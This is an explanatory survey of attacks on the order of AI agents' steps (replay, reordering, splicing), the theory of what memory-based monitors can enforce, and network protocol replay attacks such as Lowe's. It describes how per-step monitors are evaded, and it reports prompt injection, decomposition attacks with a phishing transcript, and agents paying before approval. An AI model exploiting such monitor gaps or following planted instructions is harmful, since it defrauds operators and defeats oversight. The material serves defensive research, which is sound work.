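# Attacks that exploit the order of an agent's steps rather than their content

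## What it means to attack the order of an agent's steps

An attack on the order of an agent's steps leads an AI agent to a wrong outcome through steps that each look fine on their own. The agent is allowed to take each step, and the messages and approvals behind the steps are real. The outcome is wrong because a step happens twice, happens too early, or relies on a result that belongs to someone else.

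The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, notes in an issue brief that "AI agent" has no settled definition. Its working description is roughly a system that uses external tools to pursue a goal for a user. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, describe how such a system usually works. A control program, the harness, gives a language model the task and the record of everything so far. The model either outputs a tool call (the name of a tool plus its arguments, such as an amount and an account) or determines that the task is complete. After a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record, and calls the model again. Some tools only fetch information, while others change something in the world. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* classifies these as data tools and action tools.

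A *step* is one action of the agent, usually a tool call together with its result. A *run* is the ordered record of the steps an agent takes on one task. A *session* is one bounded exchange between the agent and a user or service, with its own state, such as who the customer is, what a supervisor has approved and how much money has gone out. The same agent software can serve many sessions at once, and the queues, caches and saved states around it store results for later use.

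Because a tool call can move money or delete data, operators often run a monitor alongside the agent. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, describe a monitor as a second system that reads the interaction and flags anything harmful. It can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier or another language model. The idea long predates agents. Shirey (2007), in *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2*, says that every access must pass through a "reference monitor", that nothing else in the system may modify it, and that it must be small enough for people to test and analyse.

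Memory is not on that list. A monitor can meet all three demands and still treat every call as though it were the first. This is a *per-step check*, a monitor or rule that judges each step by itself and keeps nothing of earlier steps. With a *history-aware check*, the verdict on a step can depend on the steps before it. (There is a theory of what monitors can enforce with and without memory, but a refund is enough to show the difference.)

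### A refund of $200

Suppose an online shop lets an agent handle refunds, and a customer named Ana asks for $200 back. The shop's rules require three steps. The agent must first verify the customer (V) by checking that the person writing owns the order. It must then get a supervisor to approve the refund (A). It can pay (P) only after both steps, by sending $200 to the card on file. A correct run is V A P, with each step done once.

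The shop also has a monitor with a list of permitted actions, V, A and P. It blocks any other call the agent tries to make, such as one to delete an account.

Now take the run V A P P. Perhaps the payment service was slow to answer, so the harness timed out and resent the request, and both requests went through. Ana now has $400. The second payment has the same tool, card and amount as the first, and there is an approval on record. But the supervisor approved only one payment, and the first P used that approval. This is called *replay*, which means reusing a genuine earlier message, result, approval or action where it is no longer valid.

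In the run V P A, the money leaves before the supervisor has looked at the request. If the supervisor then approves it, the shop's accounts end up the same as after a correct run, so checking the final balance will not reveal the fault. If the supervisor refuses, it is too late to stop the payment. *Reordering* means carrying out permitted steps in an order the task's rules forbid, and it includes skipping a required step, as in V P.

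The last case is *splicing*, the insertion of a genuine step or result from one session or task into another. Suppose the supervisor has approved a $200 refund for another customer, Ben, in his own session. By accident or design, that approval ends up in Ana's run, where nobody has approved anything. The agent verifies Ana, finds the approval, and pays her. The steps are in the correct order, V A P, but labelling each one with its customer gives V (Ana), A (Ben), P (Ana), which shows that Ana was paid on Ben's approval.

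All three runs pass the shop's list because they contain only V, A and P. Splicing is the hardest to defend against, because even a history-aware check fails if its history is only a sequence of tool names. The history must also show whose approval was given. The remedy is *binding*, which ties a message, result or approval to the one run, operation and state for which it is valid. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for customer confirmations. The monitor records each confirmation with the exact action, the arguments, the resource concerned, the current revision of the database and the details shown to the user, and it accepts each confirmation only once. Under such a scheme, Ben's approval would not match Ana's refund, and there would be no unused approval for the second P in V A P P.

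The shop could use a stricter list that caps payments at $200 and allows only the card on file, but both payments in V A P P would still pass, as would the early one in V P A. Tiffany and colleagues discuss a related case in which a user asks the agent to refund whoever sent them money the week before. The agent needs the transaction history and the payment tool to do this, so even the tightest list must include both, and with those two it can send any sum to anyone. Fixed limits on the arguments do not prevent this either, because the right payee and amount are known only once the agent has read the history. Their policy requires the agent to read the history first and then checks the payment against what the agent found.

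Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, give a compact demonstration of the same gap. They took four rules:

- a refund only after a policy check
- no changes to a file after a money-laundering check
- at most two transfers
- a new confirmation before sending anything once the agent has read untrusted content

For each rule, the paper gives a short run that breaks it using only calls that also occur in a compliant run. A guard that checks each call separately missed all four violations. The paper's own monitor, which carries state from call to call, caught all four and raised no alarm on the compliant run. The runs were chosen so that a guard without memory had to miss them, so the result illustrates the logic but does not estimate how often real guards miss violations.

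### Permitted, well formed, genuine, and still wrong

A step can be "valid" in several senses. It can be permitted, meaning that the agent may take that kind of action. It can be correctly formed, with every field present and of the right type. It can be genuine, meaning that the tool or person it names produced it and nobody has altered it since. The second payment to Ana is valid in all of these senses, but it should not happen at this point in this run.

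Sankar and colleagues separate the form of a call from the decision to allow it. They write that the decision may depend on earlier actions, what the user has been shown, a prior authorization, or whether somebody has already attempted the operation. Inspecting the call alone cannot reveal those facts.

*TRAP* (Zhi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction for tool results. Let *r* be a result that a tool produced in a source context *C*ₛ, where "context" covers the task, the state of the outside world and the state of the execution. Let *B*(*r*, *C*) = 1 if *r* is correctly bound to context *C*, and 0 if it is not. In normal operation, *B*(*r*, *C*ₛ) = 1. The paper studies the failure in which an agent uses *r*, unchanged, in a target context *C*ₜ where *B*(*r*, *C*ₜ) = 0. In its example, one task looks up the status of order 1837, the result reaches a separate task that is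 meant to cancel order 2941, and the agent cancels order 1837 instead.

A checksum over the result would not have helped, because the content is intact. It would have to cover the context too. (Zhi and colleagues call this a replay, and the agent does use an old result again. It is also splicing, since the result crosses from one task into another. The two categories overlap, and Ben's approval is a replay as well if Ben has already had his refund.)

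Network engineers have long made a similar distinction. In Shirey's glossary, a "stream integrity service" protects both the bits of each packet and the sequence of the packets as a set. Some applications need only the first protection, while others must also guard against packets that arrive out of order, arrive late, never arrive, or were never sent by the source, which Shirey calls insertion. Insertion differs slightly from splicing, because a spliced approval is real but appears in the wrong place. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposal for tamper-evident logs, makes the point for agents: "The unit of harm is a sequence, not a single action."

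### Attackers and accidents

Shirey defines a replay attack on a network as malicious or fraudulent. With agents, the same record can arise without an attacker. Zhi and colleagues write their threat model for "an adversary, or equivalently a faulty runtime component", because either one can attach an old result to the wrong task and leave the agent in the same position.

An agent can also get its steps out of order without an attacker. *Beyond State Machines* (2026), which has agents carry out network procedures, lists "duplicate tool" and "wrong order" among the ordinary errors in a failed run. Sankar and colleagues tested a monitor on τ²-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which a simulated user talks to the agent. The monitor stopped 1,702 calls by five fairly small models, and 411 of those calls lacked a required earlier event or came in the wrong order. In most of the 411, the agent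 had acted before authenticating the customer or before reading the record it was about to change. Of these calls, 164 broke no rules except two that the researchers had made stricter than the benchmark's own policy. That still leaves 247, which is a lot for a setting with no attacker.

The record V A P P looks the same whether a thief, a timeout or a confused model produced the second P, so one check can stop all three. Intent matters more for estimating the damage, because accidental timeouts are unpredictable, while a person who has learned to cause them can collect a second refund every time.

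### Prompt injection and split-up requests

Two better-known attacks on agents sit close to this one.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a calendar invitation, and the agent follows them as if they came from the user. A defender can look for that hostile text, but Ana's three bad runs contain none. Zhi and colleagues compared the two attacks on matched tasks. In the replay condition, the agent received an unaltered result from another task. In the injection condition, it received an explicit instruction to act on that task's object. Two models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, ended with errors in the outside system under replay but none under injection, so in those models resistance to planted instructions did not carry over to misplaced facts.

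The other related attack is the *decomposition attack*, in which a user splits a harmful goal into requests that each seem innocent. In Pramod and colleagues' definition, the requests together accomplish the goal, but no single request does. In one of their transcripts, the agent drafts a phishing email at message 14 and commits to sending it at message 25. It then collects the passwords that come back, logs in with them, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. The steps happen in the order the plan needs, and none is repeated, early or taken from another session.

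As a rough test, an attack is on the order of steps if the same kinds of steps, each done once, in order and in the right session, would make a proper run. The refund attack meets this test because V, A and P are the steps the shop wants, but the phishing transcript would not be legitimate work even with those corrections. Pramod and colleagues also built a harder set of transcripts by inserting a harmless request, with probability one half, into each gap between harmful ones. This changes the spacing of the harmful requests but not their order, so these transcripts still count as split-up requests. A monitor with memory can help against both kinds of attack, but it needs different knowledge for each. A programmer can write down the rule "Pay only after an unused approval for this refund", but someone or something has to judge what a string of innocent requests adds up to.

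The boundary of this category is not always sharp, because it depends partly on which rules have been written. *SafetyDrift* (2026) describes an agent that reads an internal document containing credentials and then sends an email. Each step is safe on its own, but an email sent after the read can leak what the agent read, while one sent before it cannot. If no rule links the two steps, there is no forbidden order. If an operator adopts a rule like the one Xiao and colleagues tested, which requires a new confirmation for sending after an untrusted read, the same run has skipped a required step and counts as reordering.

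Real cases can also mix the types. In the retail example that Sankar and colleagues use to introduce their monitor, a tool's output contains a planted instruction, and the agent follows it by charging a price difference to the attacker's gift card without asking the customer. The planted text is prompt injection, and the missing confirmation is a skipped step. The monitor blocks the call because the customer has not confirmed and the card is not on the account, so it does not need to detect that the planted text is hostile.

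### Where the evidence comes from

Evidence about these failures comes from several fields and addresses different questions. Proofs about monitors establish, under stated assumptions, what a check without memory can never catch, but not how often that matters in practice. Network protocols, web shops and workflow engines provide long experience with replayed messages and skipped steps, including fixes that engineers have already tried, though mostly in software whose next step came from written code rather than a language model. Bug reports and security advisories can establish that a fault existed in agent software people were using, often with no sign that anyone exploited it. Controlled experiments measure rates, but in many of them the researchers planted the misplaced result themselves, so the rates describe what an agent does after a result is misplaced, not how often that happens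 without intervention.

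## Theory: what a monitor can enforce with and without memory

The shop's monitor in the refund example has a list of permitted steps, V, A and P, and no memory. It can only check whether a step is on the list, so it accepts a run exactly when every step in it is on the list.

If a per-step check accepts a set of runs, every step in those runs is on its list. It will therefore also accept any new run built from those steps, in any order or combination. Replay repeats a step, reordering shuffles or drops steps, and splicing mixes steps from different runs, so a per-step check that lets proper work through cannot stop any of the three.

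Ana's three steps have six possible orders: V A P, V P A, A V P, A P V, P V A and P A V. Only V A P follows the shop's rules, but the check accepts all six. Shortening the check's list of allowed steps does not help, because removing any letter also blocks V A P.

Limits on the amount or the card do not change the argument, because they only make the entries on the list narrower. A more capable judge has the same problem if it reads one step at a time. Suppose a language model approves V with probability 0.99, A with probability 0.98 and P with probability 0.90, each time independently. The chance that it approves a whole run is the product of these, about 0.87, whatever the order of the steps. A second P lowers the chance to about 0.79, but only because the model has one more step to judge.

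The shop could instead have the check look up the order in a database before each payment and refuse if the database already shows a refund. This works because it is no longer a per-step check; its verdict now depends on earlier payments, which the database records. The argument is the same whether this memory is inside the monitor or in a separate database.

*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) includes a small demonstration. In its basic example, two actions are each permitted, but doing both without a review in between leads to a forbidden state. An allowlist without memory allowed a forbidden state in 33 of 48 constructed cases. The paper limits this result to checks of this type under the rules it tested, and does not extend it to access control in general.

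### Safety properties

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out the limits of what memory lets a monitor enforce. The monitors in that paper watch a program step by step and halt it when it is about to break a policy. They can use a record of everything that has happened so far, but they have no information about what the program will do next or what it would have done in another run.

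Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". More exactly, a rule is a safety property if each run obeys or breaks it on its own, and if every run that breaks it has a finite beginning that no later steps can put right. The proof starts from what the monitor lacks:

- It watches one run, so the rule has to be about single runs.
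- The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad beginning pass in the hope that later steps will repair it.
- It has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps, or it never rejects it at all.

"No payment before approval" is a safety property because once the money has left without an approval, nothing that happens afterwards changes that. "No second payment on one approval" and "no payment on another customer's approval" are safety properties too, so a monitor with memory can in principle stop all three of Ana's bad runs.

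"Every approved refund gets paid in the end" is different because any finite sequence of steps can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. After V A the customer has no money yet, but P may still come, however long she waits. Schneider gives a similar example from electronic commerce, in which a monitor can keep a paid seller from doing anything except deliver the service, but cannot make the seller deliver, because the seller can stop.

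### A monitor with two states

Schneider describes these monitors as *security automata*. An automaton has a set of states, and each state determines which steps the automaton accepts and which state follows each step. The monitor runs the automaton alongside the program and halts the program if it attempts a step that the automaton doesn't accept in its current state.

Schneider's smallest example is an automaton that enforces the rule "No Send after FileRead", which might protect private files from a downloaded program. It has two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It starts in "no file read yet", where it allows every step, including Send. A FileRead moves it to "file read", and any other step leaves the state unchanged. In "file read", it allows every step except Send and stays in that state.

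In the run Send, FileRead, the message goes out while the automaton is in its starting state, and the read that follows is allowed. In the run FileRead, Send, the read moves the automaton to a state with no transition for Send, so the program halts before the message leaves. A per-step check has to treat these runs alike because they contain the same two steps, and a monitor needs only one bit of memory, recording whether a file has been read, to tell them apart.

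The refund rule needs four states. Each row below is a state, and each entry gives what happens when the agent attempts that step.

| State | V | A | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | go to Verified | stop | stop |
| Verified | stop | go to Approved | stop |
| Approved | stop | stop | go to Paid |
| Paid | stop | stop | stop |

V P A fails at its second step, and V A P P fails at the second payment. (A shop that does not mind a second identity check could add an arrow for V from Verified back to itself.)

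Schneider points out that the two-state automaton keeps messages from leaving only if every way of sending a message counts as a Send, and a large program may have many ways, some of them well hidden. Similarly, if the shop also gives its agent a general tool for calling web services, and that tool can reach the payment service, the agent can move money without any step that the monitor recognises as P.

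### Remembering what happened but not in which order

Fong (2004), in *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History*, looked at what a monitor can do with less memory. Fong's monitor keeps only the set *H* of steps that have already happened. *H* starts empty and becomes *H* ∪ {*a*} after each accepted step *a*. The monitor doesn't record the order of past steps or how many times each one occurred.

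This is enough to enforce a surprising number of rules. For "pay only after approval", the monitor allows P only if A is in *H*. For "pay at most once", it allows P only if P is not in *H*. If it also allows A only when V is in *H*, it stops both V P A and V A P P. It can do this without storing any order because it decides at the moment of payment, when every step in *H* has already happened. The monitor only lacks the order in which those past steps happened.

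Fong shows that several well-known security policies need only this. One is the Chinese Wall policy, under which a consultant who has seen one company's files may not open a competitor's. The monitor needs to record which files the consultant has opened, but not when.

The missing order matters once a step can undo the effect of an earlier one. Suppose the agent can also edit the amount of a refund (E), and the shop requires the approval to come after the last edit. The run E A P is then allowed, but A E P is not, because the supervisor approved a different amount. After two steps, the monitor has the same set, {A, E}, in both runs, so it must either allow the payment in both or block it in both. It also could not have blocked the edit in the second run without ruling out legal runs, because the supervisor can still approve the new amount after A E.

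Fong's proof has the same structure. The policy allows only the runs *a b c d* and *b a d c* and their prefixes. After the first two steps, the set of past steps is {*a*, *b*} in both runs, so a monitor that accepts both must also accept *a b d c* and *b a c d*.

One repair is to let some steps erase others from the set. Suppose an edit (E) cancels the approval (A) by deleting it from the set. Then A E leaves {E} and the monitor blocks the payment, while E A leaves {A, E} and the monitor allows it. Fong calls this forgetting, and proves that it lets a monitor enforce more rules, but not every enforceable rule, no matter what the monitor forgets.

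One rule that Xiao and colleagues tested, which allowed at most two transfers, shows why. To enforce it, a monitor has to distinguish between zero, one, and two transfers so far. But in a run that consists only of transfers, the set is either empty or contains "transfer", so it is the same after one transfer as after two. An ordinary automaton can enforce the rule with three states.

At the bottom of Fong's ordering are monitors whose automaton has a single state. These are the per-step checks.

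A monitor with partial memory can lose information it needs. *Access Control based on Execution History* (Abadi and Fournet, 2003) examined Java virtual machines and Microsoft's Common Language Runtime, which determined what code could do from the call stack, the list of calls still in progress. Suppose a trusted library calls an untrusted method, the method changes a file name and returns, and the library then deletes the file with that name. By the time of the deletion, the untrusted method has left the stack. Abadi and Fournet proposed basing the current rights on all the code that has run, including code that has finished. Each piece of code can reduce the rights, and trusted code has to restore them explicitly. The running result fits in one variable, so the monitor does not have to store the whole history. A monitor that reads only the last ten steps of an agent's run has a gap similar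 to the call stack's because it cannot account for an approval or a payment eleven steps back.

### Whose approval it was

Memory alone does not stop Ana's payment on Ben's approval, because the sequence is still V A P. If each step carries the customer's name, the rule can be "allow P(*c*) only if A(*c*) has happened", and the monitor blocks the payment because A(Ana) is missing. But Ana may be owed refunds on two separate orders, so the label should name the refund, and each payment should use up the approval for that refund. This is the form of binding, as defined earlier, that a monitor needs.

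Fong also observes that a set can preserve the order of steps if each step is labeled with its position in the run. A E then gives {(A, 1), (E, 2)}, and E A gives {(E, 1), (A, 2)}. These sets differ, and a monitor that stores only such sets can enforce everything that one with the full history can. What a monitor can enforce therefore depends on what the record includes about each step as well as how much of the record the monitor keeps.

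Tracking labels takes memory. Suppose *n* refunds are open at once and the supervisor has approved some of them. There are 2ⁿ possible sets of approved refunds. For any two different sets, some refund *r* belongs to only one of them, so the monitor has to allow P(*r*) in one case and block it in the other. It therefore needs a different state for each set, which means at least 1,024 states for ten open refunds and more than a million for twenty. Any automaton with a fixed, finite number of states will fail once enough refunds are open.

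*ResidualAuth* (2026) uses the same test to measure how much memory a monitor needs when people can delegate permissions and later revoke them. Two histories can share a state exactly when every future sequence of operations is either valid after both or invalid after both.

A monitor needs only *n* bits to record which of 2ⁿ states it is in, so a table with one row per open refund is enough. Schneider allowed automata to have infinitely many states for this kind of reason, and expected real policies to need only modest storage. That seems right for refunds but is less clear for rules about long runs. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a system that, after a failure, must undo all its actions in reverse order before it continues. No finite automaton can check this, because the list of actions to undo can grow without limit and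 the monitor must remember all of it in order.

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, adapts the theory to agents whose steps carry data such as names and amounts. Ray's monitor has a finite set of control states, registers that hold data, and a separate counter for each key. For a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, the key is the recipient plus the date. The monitor adds up the transfers under that key and blocks any transfer that would exceed the cap. Ray proves that such a monitor can enforce exactly the safety policies that its registers and counters can express, if it gets correct answers to questions about content, such as whether an email contains personal data. In practice, another model often answers those questions, and it can be wrong.

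The labels also have to be right. One of Schneider's conditions is that what the monitor reads must match what the program does. If the agent labels an approval itself and confuses Ben with Ana, the monitor will find A(Ana) in the record and let the payment through. The label should come from the approval service or another component that the agent cannot alter.

### Monitors that hold steps back

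*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) compares four kinds of monitor. A truncation automaton can only halt the program. A suppression automaton can also drop a single step and let the program continue, while an insertion automaton can add steps of its own. An *edit automaton* can do all three.

The extra abilities do not make more rules enforceable if the monitor has to let each legal step through before it looks at the next and the program may attempt steps in any order. All four kinds of monitor then enforce safety properties and nothing else. If a rule is not a safety property, some illegal beginning can still grow into a legal run. The monitor has to alter that beginning in case the program stops there, but if the program continues and the run turns out to be legal, the monitor has already interfered with it.

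Edit automata are stronger because they can hold steps back until the steps form a legal run, then release them all. Ligatti and colleagues proved that an edit automaton can enforce any property of single runs this way, as long as the runs are finite. Their example is a market where a customer takes *n* apples and pays for *n* apples, in either order. If the customer takes apples first, the monitor holds that step back and releases both steps if the matching payment comes next. Otherwise, it issues a warning and aborts the transaction. If the customer pays first, the monitor holds the payment while the customer looks around, and releases both steps once the customer takes the apples. The automaton has infinitely many states because it has to remember *n*.

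The same idea would repair one of Ana's runs. When the agent attempts V P A, an edit automaton can hold P, let A through, and release P only after the supervisor approves. The payment service then receives its request in the correct order, or receives no request if the supervisor refuses.

This works only if the agent can continue without the result of the step the monitor is holding. In later work on programs that may run forever, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, illustrate the difficulty with an email example. A monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, check what the program does with it, and then decide that the message was never sent. Many of an agent's tool calls are like this, because the model needs the result before it can choose its next step.

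Ray makes this restriction part of the theory. An agent's monitor is usually a gate, which must allow or block a call before the call takes irreversible effect. Consider the rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can enforce it by holding each payment until the confirmation arrives. A gate cannot. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it has spoiled the legal run in which the confirmation would have come next. Ray concludes that gates are strictly weaker than edit automata, and that allowing a gate to substitute a different call does not enlarge the class of rules it can enforce. (Substitution can still make an agent more useful, and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system that steers the model towards a compliant call instead of merely refusing a bad one.)

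So a gate can block an agent's wrong actions but cannot make it take the right ones. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) reports this pattern for a gate that refuses a bad booking and then lets the agent continue, where the remaining failures are omissions. This limit mostly doesn't matter for attacks on the order of steps, since the damage usually comes from a step that should not have happened. It matters more when the attack consists of a missing final step, such as a cancellation that the agent never sends.

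### What one run cannot reveal

Even a monitor that remembers every step with all its labels cannot enforce some policies. Information flow is the standard example. A message leaks a secret if the message would have been different had the secret been different, so detecting a leak requires knowing about runs that did not happen. Schneider notes that such a policy is not a property of single runs, so no monitor of the kind described above can enforce it exactly.

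*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this to an agent that schedules meetings. The user allows it to share which times are free, but not why the other times are busy. Suppose two runs have the same request and free times, but in one of them a busy block is a confidential interview. If the agent offers different times in the two runs, the reason for the busy block has influenced what it disclosed, even though each offer looks ordinary on its own.

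In the paper's notation, a run *t* has a request low(*t*), private context hi(*t*) and an outward disclosure obs(*t*). The function *D* picks out the part of the context that the user's purpose allows the agent to use, here the free times. The function *α* keeps the parts of the disclosure that the policy cares about. The policy requires, for every pair of runs *t* and *t*′:

if low(*t*) = low(*t*′) and *D*(hi(*t*)) = *D*(hi(*t*′)), then *α*(obs(*t*)) = *α*(obs(*t*′)).

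Now let *t* and *t*′ be the same run. The condition holds because everything equals itself, so every run is compliant when taken alone. A monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can therefore never raise any alarm, no matter how capable the model inside it is.

Pandey and colleagues also tested nine language models as judges. When shown one action at a time, the models almost always approved a constructed violation, and blocked it about as often as a harmless comparison case. The same models flagged it when shown both runs together. None of the six existing guardrails the researchers surveyed compares runs. Because a language model's choices are partly random, two offers might differ by chance, so comparing runs can give a monitor only statistical evidence of a leak.

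Operators can fall back on a stricter rule that concerns single runs, such as Schneider's "No Send after FileRead". It stops leaks by message after a file read, but it also blocks every harmless message sent after one. In the *SafetyDrift* case, the order of the steps does not show whether the credentials influenced the email, so an operator using such a rule has to treat every such email as suspect. Ana's three runs do not have this problem, because each breaks the shop's rules on its own once the record has the right labels.

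### Steps a monitor can see but not stop

Schneider showed that every rule a monitor can enforce is a safety property, but not every safety property is enforceable. Schneider's counterexample is a rule that nobody may wait for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds. A monitor cannot enforce this rule because halting the program does not stop time from passing.

Basin and colleagues turned this observation into an exact theory by dividing steps into *controllable* ones, which the monitor can prevent, and *only observable* ones, which it can merely record. They compare two rules about time:

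- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three time units.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first.

Both are safety properties in the ordinary sense. The monitor can enforce the login rule because it can block the login, even though it controls neither the failure nor the clock. It cannot enforce the delivery rule, because once three time units have passed without a delivery, the next tick of the clock breaks the rule, and by then it is too late to stop the system.

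Under their theorem, a monitor can enforce a rule exactly when three conditions hold: the step that makes a violation final is always controllable, a program can decide which beginnings are legal, and the empty run is legal. In the shop example, the monitor can enforce "an approval lapses after an hour" by checking the clock and refusing a late payment, but it cannot enforce "an approved refund reaches the customer within an hour."

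*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) applies the distinction to safeguards for AI systems, which can suppress only events that the system controls and can base their decisions only on what they observe. The shop's timeout shows why the monitor's position matters. In V A P P, the model may have asked for one payment, which the harness then sent twice. A monitor between the model and the harness would record only V A P. Even with unlimited memory and the right rule, it would miss the second payment, because the repeat happens after the request has passed the monitor. To stop it, the shop needs a check where payment requests arrive that can recognise the second request as a copy of the first.

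## Network protocols: replayed messages, skipped steps and mixed sessions

A payment service that receives two identical requests has to determine whether two payments are due or the same request arrived twice. Designers of network protocols have worked on this kind of problem since the 1970s. A protocol is a fixed script for who sends which message and when, and its designers usually assume that an attacker carries the messages.

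In *Using Encryption for Authentication in Large Networks of Computers*, Needham and Schroeder (1978) assumed that an intruder could put a computer on every path through the network, and so could alter messages, copy parts of them, replay them or send false ones. They conceded that this might seem extreme, but thought it the only safe assumption for a designer.

### An attacker who handles every message

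Dolev and Yao (1983), in *On the Security of Public Key Protocols*, turned this assumption into a mathematical model. Their attacker can obtain any message on the network and, as a legitimate user, can start conversations with other users and receive theirs, but cannot break the encryption. Any successful attack in the model therefore comes from moving, copying and relabelling messages, or from getting honest users to process them.

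In one of their examples, Alice sends Bob a secret that only Bob can decrypt, with her name unencrypted on the outside. Bob confirms receipt by sending the secret back, encrypted for the person named on the outside. The attacker intercepts Alice's message, replaces her name with their own, and passes it on to Bob, who follows the protocol and sends back the secret encrypted for the attacker.

In Dolev and Yao's model, the protocol becomes secure if each sender puts their name inside the encryption, next to the secret. They found that adding another layer of encryption to this repaired version made it insecure again, because the attacker could break it by feeding Bob's reply to Alice in new conversations. Intuition is a poor guide to whether such protocols are secure, so they also gave an efficient algorithm that decides it.

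### A genuine ticket for an old key

Needham and Schroeder's shared-key protocol lets Alice and Bob set up a private conversation with the help of a trusted server. Each of them already shares a long-term key with the server, but they have no key in common. The protocol has five messages:

1. Alice asks the server for a key to use with Bob, and includes a number *N*₁ that she has not used before.
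2. The server replies, encrypted for Alice, with *N*₁, Bob's name, a new session key *K* and a ticket. The ticket contains *K* and Alice's name, encrypted for Bob.
3. Alice sends Bob the ticket.
4. Bob picks a number *N*₂ and sends it to Alice, encrypted with *K*.
5. Alice sends back *N*₂ − 1, encrypted with *K*.

A number like *N*₁ is a *nonce*, a value meant to be used only once. When *N*₁ comes back in the server's reply, Alice knows the reply answers her current request. Without it, an attacker could substitute an old reply and make her reuse an old key. Nonces are the simplest way to get *freshness*, the property that a message belongs to the current exchange and state.

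The ticket contains no nonce from Bob, so he cannot recognise an old ticket unless he remembers every key Alice has used with him. Needham and Schroeder therefore added the last two messages as a challenge that only someone who knows *K* can answer.

Denning and Sacco (1981), in *Timestamps in Key Distribution Protocols*, considered what happens if an attacker learns an old session key. If the attacker has also recorded the matching ticket, they can send it to Bob again and use the old key to answer his challenge. Bob then believes he is talking to Alice. The ticket is genuine and the answer is correct, but Alice may have ended that conversation months ago. Schroeder, Gifford and Needham, in *Authentication Revisited*, accepted that an attacker could keep impersonating Alice indefinitely, and discussed a solution.

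Denning and Sacco's repair puts a timestamp in the ticket so that Bob can refuse old tickets. The timestamp also makes the challenge unnecessary, which saves two messages. But without the challenge, an attacker can send a second copy of the ticket while the timestamp is still recent, and Bob accepts it as a second session although Alice started only one. Lowe pointed out this smaller gap in 1997, and the Security Protocols Open Repository records it in *Denning-Sacco shared key*. The attack corresponds to V A P P, where one approval leads to two payments.

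Needham and Schroeder had already described a way to close this gap in their paper's section on electronic mail. A mail recipient cannot challenge a sender who may be offline, so each message carries the time of sending. The recipient keeps a register of senders and timestamps, and rejects any message that is already on the register or older than a fixed limit. To keep the register small, the recipient can delete entries older than the limit, because the age check would reject those messages anyway.

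Timestamps need clocks that roughly agree, while nonces need an extra exchange of messages. Neuman and Stubblebine (1993) reported in *A Note on the Use of Timestamps as Nonces* that most production authentication services at the time used timestamps, despite concerns about their security.

### Lowe's attack: two honest conversations

Needham and Schroeder also gave a version of their protocol for public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message for Bob but only Bob can decrypt it. If both parties know each other's public keys, the protocol needs only three messages. Alice sends Bob a nonce and her name. Bob returns her nonce with one of his own, and Alice sends his nonce back. The sender encrypts each message for its recipient, so each party seems to prove its identity by decrypting the other's nonce.

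Seventeen years later, Lowe (1995) showed in *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* that an intruder can pose as Alice to Bob without a stolen key or an old message. Alice only has to start an ordinary conversation with the intruder, here called Ivan, who is a legitimate user of the network.

| Conversation | From | To | Encrypted for | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
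| Alice and Ivan | Alice | Ivan | Ivan | *N*₁, Alice |
| "Alice" and Bob | Ivan, as Alice | Bob | Bob | *N*₁, Alice |
| "Alice" and Bob | Bob | Alice (Ivan intercepts) | Alice | *N*₁, *N*₂ |
| Alice and Ivan | Ivan | Alice | Alice | *N*₁, *N*₂ |
| Alice and Ivan | Alice | Ivan | Ivan | *N*₂ |
| "Alice" and Bob | Ivan, as Alice | Bob | Bob | *N*₂ |

Ivan cannot read Bob's reply, but he can forward it to Alice, who is expecting a message of that form from Ivan. She decrypts it and returns *N*₂, as the protocol requires, and Ivan uses *N*₂ to finish the conversation with Bob. Alice and Bob have followed their instructions, and every message is correctly formed. The fault is that Alice accepts Bob's reply in a different conversation from the one it belongs to. In Lowe's example Bob is a bank, and Ivan can now pose as Alice and ask it to move £1,000 into Ivan's account.

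The repair adds Bob's name to his reply. Alice will then reject it, because in that conversation she expects Ivan's name. This ties the reply to its conversation, much as an approval that names Ben's refund cannot authorize Ana's.

*Breaking and Fixing the Needham-Schroeder Public-Key Protocol Using FDR* (Lowe, 1996) showed that a computer could find the same attack by searching the possible behaviours of a small system. The search found no attack on the repaired protocol, and Lowe then proved that a system of any size is secure if the small one is. Needham and Schroeder had asked for such methods in 1978, warning of "extremely subtle errors that are unlikely to be detected in normal operation."

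### Which defence stops which replay

*A Taxonomy of Replay Attacks* (Syverson, 1994) classifies replays by where the reused message comes from. The message can come from an earlier run (one execution of the protocol), from another run that overlaps with the present one, or from the present run itself. Syverson calls the overlapping case an *interleaving*, and Lowe's attack is an example of it. The paper's definition of replay also covers splicing.

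This classification shows what two common defences can do. A freshness check rejects messages that are too old, and a run identifier ties each message to one run. The table applies Syverson's conclusions to approvals in the refund shop, treating each refund as a run.

| Source of the reused approval | Shop example | Freshness check | Run identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier run | Last month's approval for Ana | stops it | stops it |
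| An overlapping run | Ben's approval from a minute ago | misses it | stops it |
| The same run | Ana's own approval, used twice | misses it | misses it |

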